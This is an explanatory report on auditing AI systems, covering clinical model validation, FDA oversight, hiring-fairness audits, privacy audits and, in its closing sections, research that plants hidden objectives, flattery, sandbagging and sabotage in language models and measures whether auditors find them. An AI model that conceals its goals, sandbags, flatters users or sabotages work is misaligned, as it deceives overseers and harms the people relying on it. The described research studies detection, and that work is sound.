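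In 2021, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published an independent test of a model that predicts sepsis. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. When a patient with sepsis was compared with one without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and generated alerts for 18% of all patients. These figures imply that about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

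Many of the correct alerts were also of little use because doctors had already started treatment. The Michigan team found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged about 38 hospital stays for every patient an alert might have helped.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, which the study had not taken into account. In 2022 the company revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data first. This was sensible, but it meant that hospitals could no longer use a single national accuracy figure to predict how well the model would work for them.

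Hospitals had adopted Epic's model without FDA clearance, so the case is better evidence of what can happen without independent validation than of the quality of FDA review.

### When treatment changes the ground truth

When a medical AI correctly warns of an event, the warning can help prevent it, and may then look like a false alarm. Robotaxi crashes are easier to measure because they can be counted regardless of what the software predicted.

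Suppose that 100 patients are about to develop sepsis and a model flags 80 of them. Doctors give those 80 antibiotics, and 40 of them never develop it. The records then show 60 cases of sepsis, 40 of which the model flagged, so its measured sensitivity is 67% instead of 80%. The 40 patients who avoided sepsis because of the warning count as false alarms. More effective treatment would lower the measured sensitivity further. If the developer then retrains the model on these records, it will learn to rate similar patients as low risk.

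Doctors' actions can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, the order appears in the patient's record, and a model that reads the record raises its score. In 2024, another University of Michigan study tested Epic's model using only scores from before doctors ordered a culture, and found that it did about as well as guessing, because much of its apparent skill had come from records of what doctors did once they suspected sepsis.

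Hospitals can run a silent trial to keep an AI system's alerts from affecting the patient outcomes used to evaluate it. The software processes live patient data, but staff don't see its output. Researchers later compare the hidden alerts with what happened. Ordinary care still affects the outcomes, and researchers must still exclude information that reveals a doctor's suspicions. A silent trial also can't show how staff would respond to the alerts, including whether they would ignore them or trust them too much. The hospital has to decide beforehand what to do if someone reviewing the hidden output sees that a patient is in danger.

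Measuring the effect on patients requires showing the alerts to some clinicians and not to others, preferably at random, and comparing how many patients die or suffer complications in each group. This method doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular alert was correct, but it can require a very large number of patients, as the earlier calculation shows.

### The FDA's two axes

Generative AI makes this harder because it can produce an almost unlimited range of outputs. In August 2026 the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* set out a possible way to decide how much evidence each product needs. It would rate each of a product's functions by how independently the software acts and how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. The levels of independence range from offering information, through directing the user towards an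 action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the examples the agency gives, four of which fit into a simple grid.

| | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Software informs or advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
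| Software acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The chest pain example would apply to a triage chatbot that the FDA regarded as a medical device. Adding "talk to your doctor" to the answer would not make it less directive. The agency is also considering both advice that is too cautious and advice that is not cautious enough. Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI enabled medical device oversight* (2026) explains that overly cautious advice can cause anxiety, unnecessary care and a loss of trust.

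Under the proposal, developers would first put the finished product, not just its underlying language model, through benchmarks. They would then confirm its performance in one or more of five ways, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour:

- retrospective tests on real patient data
- silent trials, which the FDA calls shadow deployment
- consultations with actors trained to play patients
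- clinicians' judgements of real cases
- prospective studies, sometimes randomised

The proposal doesn't specify which of these a given product would need. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not set a level of evidence for each region of the grid or explained how to tell whether a function counts as a medical device. The FDA's paper is for discussion only, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

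The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the general approach of placing products on two axes but asks for objective criteria for doing so. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design around them instead of reducing risk. It also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default, which the FDA does because patients can't check the output. The FDA's argument is strong when a patient acts on the advice alone at home, but weak when the software prepares questions for an appointment.

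The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release if the manufacturer monitors the product closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this. It argues that a pre-release study covers only one version of the product and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues as the software and its users change. But it can detect a harmful failure only after patients have encountered it, so relying on it is more attractive for acne software than for stroke software, where a failure can do more harm. Monitoring also depends on hospitals finding out what the right answer was.

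### Monitoring in hospitals

The FDA is still looking for a good way to do this monitoring. In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, announced that the agency had contracted ECRI to help develop one. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is seeking hospitals to help build a framework for measuring how AI devices perform over time. Schabacker named no participating hospitals and gave no timetable.

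A method that works across hospitals has to allow for their differences. In the earlier example, the share of true alarms can quadruple when a condition is more common, even though the software is the same. Schabacker also noted that medical technology can perform differently depending on patients' skin colour. A national average could hide such differences, as well as drift at a single hospital.

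ECRI has also expanded its network for reporting medical device problems to include AI, and has begun to receive reports. These can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to measure. But like federal crash reports without mileage, they can't be used on their own to calculate a failure rate, and staff can't report a missed tumour until somebody finds it.

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to catch mistakes made by AI software. Schabacker questioned how much protection this gives when the clinician only glances at an X-ray. A hospital could test this by giving reviewers images that it knows the software got wrong and counting how many of the errors they catch. It also needs to decide in advance who may switch the software off and who may turn it back on.

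### The Utah prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first-time prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot covers adults and treatments applied to the skin, and excludes severe acne. On the FDA's grid, the system would rate as very independent, with mistakes that would usually be minor.

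Human oversight decreases in three stages. Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives the company's description:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case with a side effect or an escalation.

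To move to the next stage, Nolla must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

If 100 pilot patients had no serious adverse events, the zero-failure bound would establish with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. With 500 patients, the bound falls to 0.6%, which would still allow 600 serious events if 100,000 people used the system. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of no serious events among 100 patients and a 61% chance of none among 500. The pilot could therefore meet a target of zero serious events at both stages without showing that such events are rare enough for wide use.

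The agreement target is much looser. It allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases, and a system that agreed in exactly 95 of them could have a true agreement rate as low as 89%.

Agreement is also only a proxy for safety. Physicians who see a proposed prescription may approve one they would not have chosen themselves, because it is good enough or because seeing it influenced them. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This figure would be more informative if the clinicians had written their own prescriptions before seeing the system's, and if Nolla reported how often two clinicians agree with each other.

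Doctors have decades of experience with these treatments, which is the best reason to expect little harm from the pilot. The test results will add little to what doctors know about the drugs, but they could show whether the system chooses patients correctly. A rare mistake, such as prescribing acne cream for a skin cancer, would matter more than dozens of minor disagreements.

Such mistakes will be harder to find in the third stage. Suppose the system makes five serious errors in its next 5,000 cases and none of them leads to an escalation or a reported side effect. A random 10% sample of those cases has about a 59% chance of missing all five.

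The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026 about an earlier pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. For the acne pilot, the department's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from excluding liability for medical harm in its terms of service. This gives the company a financial reason to look for errors that the sample would miss.

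## Hiring, criminal justice and the measurement of fairness

American employers have had a numerical measure of discrimination since the 1970s, while health regulators are still looking for a comparable measure of unsafe advice. The discrimination measure can be calculated quickly from a list of applicants. Disagreements in this field are mostly about what the number means, who must publish it and what should happen when it is bad.

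### The four-fifths rule

The measure compares how often different groups of applicants get through a stage of hiring:

selection rate = applicants from the group who advance ÷ all applicants from the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants, of whom 50 men and 40 women advance. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 40% / 50% = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. This employer just passes, but if one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78.

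The federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights laws has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it can arise by chance. If the men and women in this example all had the same 50% chance of advancing, one group's ratio would still fall below 0.8 about one time in ten. The rule can also miss large gaps. If 99% of men and 90% of women pass a screening test, the women's ratio is 0.91, well above 0.8, although the test rejects women ten times as often as men. The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score very well.

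The rule may no longer describe federal practice. In *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, Mills (2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on adverse impact contradicts Title VII, the main American law against job discrimination. But the rule had already shaped how auditors assess hiring software.

### The COMPAS dispute

American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it rated high risk, differed by race. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a later check using auditing software that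 validated both claims.

A made-up example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people in each of two groups as high or low risk. The groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group reoffends.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 420 of 600 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
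| Low-risk people who reoffend | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 180 of 500 (36%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, since people with the same rating reoffend at the same rate in both groups. But among people who would never have reoffended, those in group A are nearly twice as likely as those in the other group to get a high-risk rating.

This follows from a formula that links the two measures. Precision here is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and sensitivity is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.

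false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × sensitivity

For group A this gives 1 × 0.43 × 0.84 = 0.36, and for group B 0.67 × 0.43 × 0.70 = 0.20. Calibration makes the middle term the same for both groups, and the developer can't change the first term. The false positive rates can therefore match only if the tool catches a smaller share of reoffenders in group A than in group B. The developer could arrange this by moving 267 randomly chosen members of group A from high risk to low. Group A's false positive rate would fall to 20%, but 40% of its low-risk members would now reoffend, compared with 20% in group B. With a two-level rating, the groups can match on both calibration and false positive rate only if their base rates are equal or the high-risk ratings are never wrong.

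A judge has good reason to want calibration, because a rating that means different things for different defendants is hard to use, but a defendant who would not have reoffended has equally good reason to care about the false positive rate. More data won't settle which matters more, because that depends on who should bear the harm from the tool's mistakes.

Police and courts record arrests and convictions, not offences. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the groups' recorded base rates will differ even if their behaviour doesn't. A tool calibrated to those records would overestimate that group's offending.

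### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 sets a single measure of fairness for software that screens people for jobs or promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers that use such software must have it tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

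The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity, because few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, so the impact ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio is about 0.66.

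Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that figure, though it may be breaking other laws. The audits also don't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that links this omission to industry lobbying.

In practice, employers decide whether New York City's AI hiring law applies to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations in which the law applies: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different obligations. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, explains that companies fall outside the law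 as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. An outsider would struggle to check this because it depends on how much a recruiter was thinking about the score.

### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about the tool. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

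No one can tell from these counts how many employers broke the law. A company with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, might consider its software out of scope, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

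Two studies of the audits that employers did publish seem to conflict. Wright and colleagues found that 9 of 386 impact ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8, although their paper elsewhere gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which doesn't match this count. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

Much of the gap could come from counting ratios in one figure and reports in the other. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios were low and these were scattered at random, about half of all reports of that size would contain at least one. Neither figure is a good summary by itself, because the share of ratios makes a serious disparity for one group look negligible, and the share of reports counts a single ratio that is low by chance as a failure.

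Both figures probably make the tools on the market look better than they are. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Their lawyers may have had good reason to advise against posting, because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

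Missing data makes the ratios less certain than they look. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

lowest rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

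Suppose another 20 applicants in the earlier example had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If those 20 women all advanced, the ratio would be 1. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, the lower bound was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. They accept that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

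Some audits contain almost no information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's software that seem to include results from the same analyses. The law also lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, as they did in 16% of reports. In at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores produce impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

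### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, which misrouted 75% of them. One caller was told to complain to the employer in question, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

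DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But researchers had identified all 32 companies through their published audits, so the exercise could not have found an employer that failed to publish a required audit. The low number of complaints isn't reassuring either, since rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved.

The city agreed to carry out 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The promised changes include better training, closer checks of published audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to start investigations, but the comptroller concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. Timko and Schmidt, who describe the city's reply, work for DCI Consulting.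 The firm conducted the audits behind a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and it would gain from stricter enforcement.

Enforcement may be changing in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. The city has also ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026). More staff would help DCWP check employers' published audits, but wouldn't by themselves bring more employers under the audit law.

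### The case for a modest published number

Outsiders could find most of these faults only because Local Law 144 made employers publish audit results. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate bounds because the law requires auditors to state how many applicants they left out for lack of demographic data. The comptroller could contradict DCWP because both could read the same 32 companies' audits. Wright and colleagues, among the law's sharpest critics, also defend it as a first step that makes employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. They offer little evidence of this effect, though one employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

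Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any tool that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Employers would then no longer decide whether the law covers their tools, and a missing audit would be much easier to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public repository of audits in a standard format, which would stop companies from overwriting last year's results.

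A pass mark is harder to design. If the city required every ratio to reach 0.8, more than half of the published audits would fail, some because of chance results in small groups. Employers would also have a stronger reason to keep their tools out of scope. A better rule might require a larger sample or an explanation when a ratio is low, and reserve penalties for disparities that persist.

Any pass mark also needs to be compared with human recruiters' impact ratios, which the law doesn't require employers to publish. An applicant who avoids a tool with a ratio of 0.75 might instead be screened by a recruiter with a lower one. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were similar except for the names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback, an impact ratio of 0.67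 for those with Black-sounding names. Because the researchers controlled the qualifications, this is much stronger evidence of discrimination than the same ratio among real applicants would be. An auditor could send matched résumés to both an employer's software and its recruiters, and compare the results.

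## Auditing the training of a model

An employer can tell from an impact ratio of 0.6 that its hiring software favours one group, but not why. The cause may be the résumés the developer trained it on, or the old hiring decisions it learned to imitate. Auditors who examine a model's training look for such causes. They can examine the training data, test whether the model leaks it, inspect the developer's procedures, or search the trained model for behaviour that its developer didn't intend.

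### Training data

A data auditor needs the data and records of its provenance, meaning where each item came from and on what terms, but few outsiders get either. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that evaluations commonly overlook provenance. In their list of who can audit what, only a company's own teams examine training pipelines and datasets. Much of what outsiders know about data audits therefore comes from public datasets.

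The best-known audit of training data examined LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for images of child sexual abuse, using a method described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel couldn't download the images to inspect them, because possessing such material is a crime. He started from links that an automatic filter had rated as very likely unsafe, and compared digital fingerprints of those images with databases of known abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them when the report came out. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in 2024, but this didn't change the models that developers had already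 trained on the original.

Suspected material makes up about one in 1.8 million entries. A random sample of a million images would have had a 58% chance of containing none, so an auditor has to search for material this rare instead of sampling. The true number was probably higher, because fingerprints mainly find images that somebody has already reported, and some links no longer worked by 2023.

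Random sampling works better for common problems. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined about 0.1% of CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image links. They found thousands of identity documents, such as passports and credit cards, and estimated that the curators' face-blurring software had missed about 102 million faces in the full dataset.

For proprietary models, the public mostly gets summaries of the training data. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the web domains they scraped most heavily. California has required a summary of training datasets since January 2026. Readers can learn from these summaries that a developer used a certain type of source, but they can't check whether the data contains an abuse image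 or a leaked medical record.

Auditors can also check who is represented in the data. Mökander cites a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that software for identifying gender in photographs was significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. Auditors could then count the faces from each group in the training data, but image collections seldom record skin tone. Auditors of hiring software face the same problem of missing data. Even equal counts wouldn't guarantee equal accuracy, because the photographs of one group might be mostly of poor quality.

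### Privacy

A hospital that trains a model on patients' records needs to know whether someone could use the model to learn what was in them. Privacy auditors have an advantage over most safety auditors, because a formal definition came first and the audit followed from it. Computer scientists published the definition, called differential privacy, in 2006. It requires that adding or removing one person's data has little effect on the probability of any outcome:

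P(outcome with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits the leakage, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, one person's data can make an outcome at most 11% more likely. If ε is 4, it can make the outcome up to 55 times as likely.

Developers usually meet the definition of differential privacy by adding random noise during training, and a mathematical proof gives an upper bound on ε. A privacy audit gives a lower bound instead, as Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski explain in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023). An audit is useful even when a method has a proof, because the code may not do what the proof assumes. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) warns that such bugs will become more common as fewer of the people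 writing the code are experts. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues found a bug in code with a claimed ε of 0.21, and their audit showed that the real value was at least 2.79.

The classic audit works as follows:

1. The auditor writes a canary, a distinctive record such as an invented patient note.
2. The auditor trains many copies of the model, half with the canary in the data and half without it.
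3. For each copy, the auditor checks how confidently the model predicts the canary's text, and guesses whether the canary was in its training data.
4. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of copies trained with the canary for which the auditor guesses "yes". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other copies for which the auditor also guesses "yes".

A "yes" is an outcome like any other, so the definition applies to it. With δ at zero, TPR can't exceed e^ε × FPR, which gives:

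ε ≥ ln(TPR ÷ FPR)

If the auditor recognises the canary half the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, ε is at least ln(0.5 ÷ 0.01) = ln 50, or about 3.9. A developer who had promised an ε of 2 would have to look for a bug.

This assumes that the auditor knows the two rates exactly. Suppose the auditor estimated the 50% and 1% from 100 copies with the canary and 100 without. At 95% confidence, the auditor could show only that ε is at least 2.0. Even an auditor who guessed right for all 200 copies could show only that ε is at least 3.3. Training 200 copies is inconvenient for a small model and infeasible for a large language model.

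Steinke and colleagues' method needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries went in and may abstain on the doubtful ones. If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the chance that any guess is right to e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). Rearranging this gives a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln(share of guesses that are right ÷ share that are wrong)

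If 90 out of 100 guesses are right, the formula gives ln 9, or about 2.2. Allowing for luck at 95% confidence reduces this to 1.6.

*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that the saving can make the bound looser. If the model in this example had a proven limit of ε = 4, the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4. A low result may mean that the model leaks little or that the auditor guessed badly.

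Recent work tries to narrow this gap. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant in which the auditor prepares several sets of canaries and guesses which canary in each set went into the data. This gives better estimates. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) finds that an audit's quality depends heavily on the choice of canaries. For language models, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) generates canaries with another model set to produce unusually random text. Odd records like these are easier to detect, so they show the risk to the most exposed person in the data, not to a typical one. Auditors can also plant the same canary several times to test how well the model protects a secret shared by a small group such as a family.

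This kind of audit requires adding canaries before training, so an outsider can't run it on a finished model. The definition also doesn't specify an acceptable ε, so the hospital has to choose one. But auditors who disagree about the limit can agree on what they are measuring, which isn't yet true of triage advice.

### Procedures and proof of training

Some auditors examine how a developer works instead of examining its model. Mökander calls these audits process-oriented and traces part of their ancestry to workplace safety, where auditors compare what a business does with what its own policies and the law require. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, an early and influential procedure for a company's own auditors. It has five stages, which would apply to a triage chatbot roughly like this:

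- Scoping: the auditors write down what the chatbot is for and how it could hurt patients.
- Mapping: they work out who built each part and who is responsible for it.
- Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the team should have produced, such as descriptions of the training data. A missing document is itself a finding.
- Testing: they try to make the chatbot fail in the ways they listed.
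- Reflection: they weigh the remaining risks and recommend changes, or recommend against release.

Internal auditors have full access and can act before launch. But they work for the company they audit, and a manager with a deadline may overrule them. Mökander notes that safety audits in other industries sometimes become box-ticking exercises, which can make accidents more likely by creating a false sense of security.

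Procedural auditors rely heavily on records. A training log might list the order of the training data, the developer's settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. But a developer who had used forbidden data could leave it out of the log.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to catch false claims about a model's training data. The developer commits to the random numbers before training, and later gives a verifier the data, code and checkpoints. The verifier picks some stretches of training, reruns each from its starting checkpoint, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A second test needs less computation. Models temporarily become unusually good at predicting data they have just seen, so the verifier can look for this effect in the data the developer says it used. In experiments,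 these checks caught a wide range of attempted forgeries.

Spot checks are good at finding large lies but usually miss small ones. If 3% of the stretches of training are falsely reported, rerunning 100 random ones will expose at least one about 95% of the time. If only one in 10,000 is false, which might be enough to slip in a few harmful documents, the same checks will miss it 99% of the time. Reruns also seldom match exactly, because computer chips round numbers differently. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a change among them.

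Many developers would refuse to hand over their data. With a zero-knowledge proof, they might not have to, since a developer could prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. It took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for many thousands of steps, so the method is far from practical for them.

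Even a flawless proof would show only that the model came from the stated data and code. Developers often can't predict what a model will learn from its data, so somebody also has to examine the trained model.

### The search for planted objectives

It's hard to know how good auditors are at finding hidden flaws, because nobody has a list of the flaws they missed. Researchers get around this by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

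Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it expected to score well with a reward model, the software that grades answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then investigated it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. This suggests that access matters a great deal, though four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

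AI agents can play the same game repeatedly because their operators can restart them with no memory of earlier attempts, whereas people know the answer after playing once. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in 2025, reports that a single agent found the objective in this game 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The agents did best when they could search the training data and use interpretability tools, which translate some of a model's internal activity into terms people can read. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so they may score lower on other models.

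*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive set of planted flaws so far. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour is flattering every user, another is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third is giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total. The training against confession was necessary because models taught from documents had confessed in response to about half of the test prompts.

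An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, and read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
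| Chat, and make the model begin its replies with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Chat, and make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and make the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without these prompts, the same techniques worked no better than chatting, partly because the agent barely used them. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the audited model continue plain text, it never did so.

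Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked especially well on the model that favoured Anthropic's staff. It wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test next. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely found it just by chatting with the model.

Some tools made the agent worse. Adjusting a model to be more honest often led it to report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. The Petri transcripts mostly concerned dramatic scenarios such as sabotage, and agents that read them spent less time looking for anything else.

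The researchers' training method affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had been trained on documents. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had been trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden flaw would resemble.

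### False alarms

AuditBench can't measure false alarms because every model in it has a planted flaw and nine wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score. An auditor who suspects every model would be useless in practice, so other auditing games also include models without planted flaws.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game in which the auditors at first classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly concluded that all three sound models were hiding their abilities.

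Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had better results with an easier task in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. They then ran a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, judging each saboteur more than 97% likely to be a saboteur and each benign model less than 50% likely.

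The automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations had flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent averaged thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder faults. The human found the other two by reading the worst-scoring conversations.

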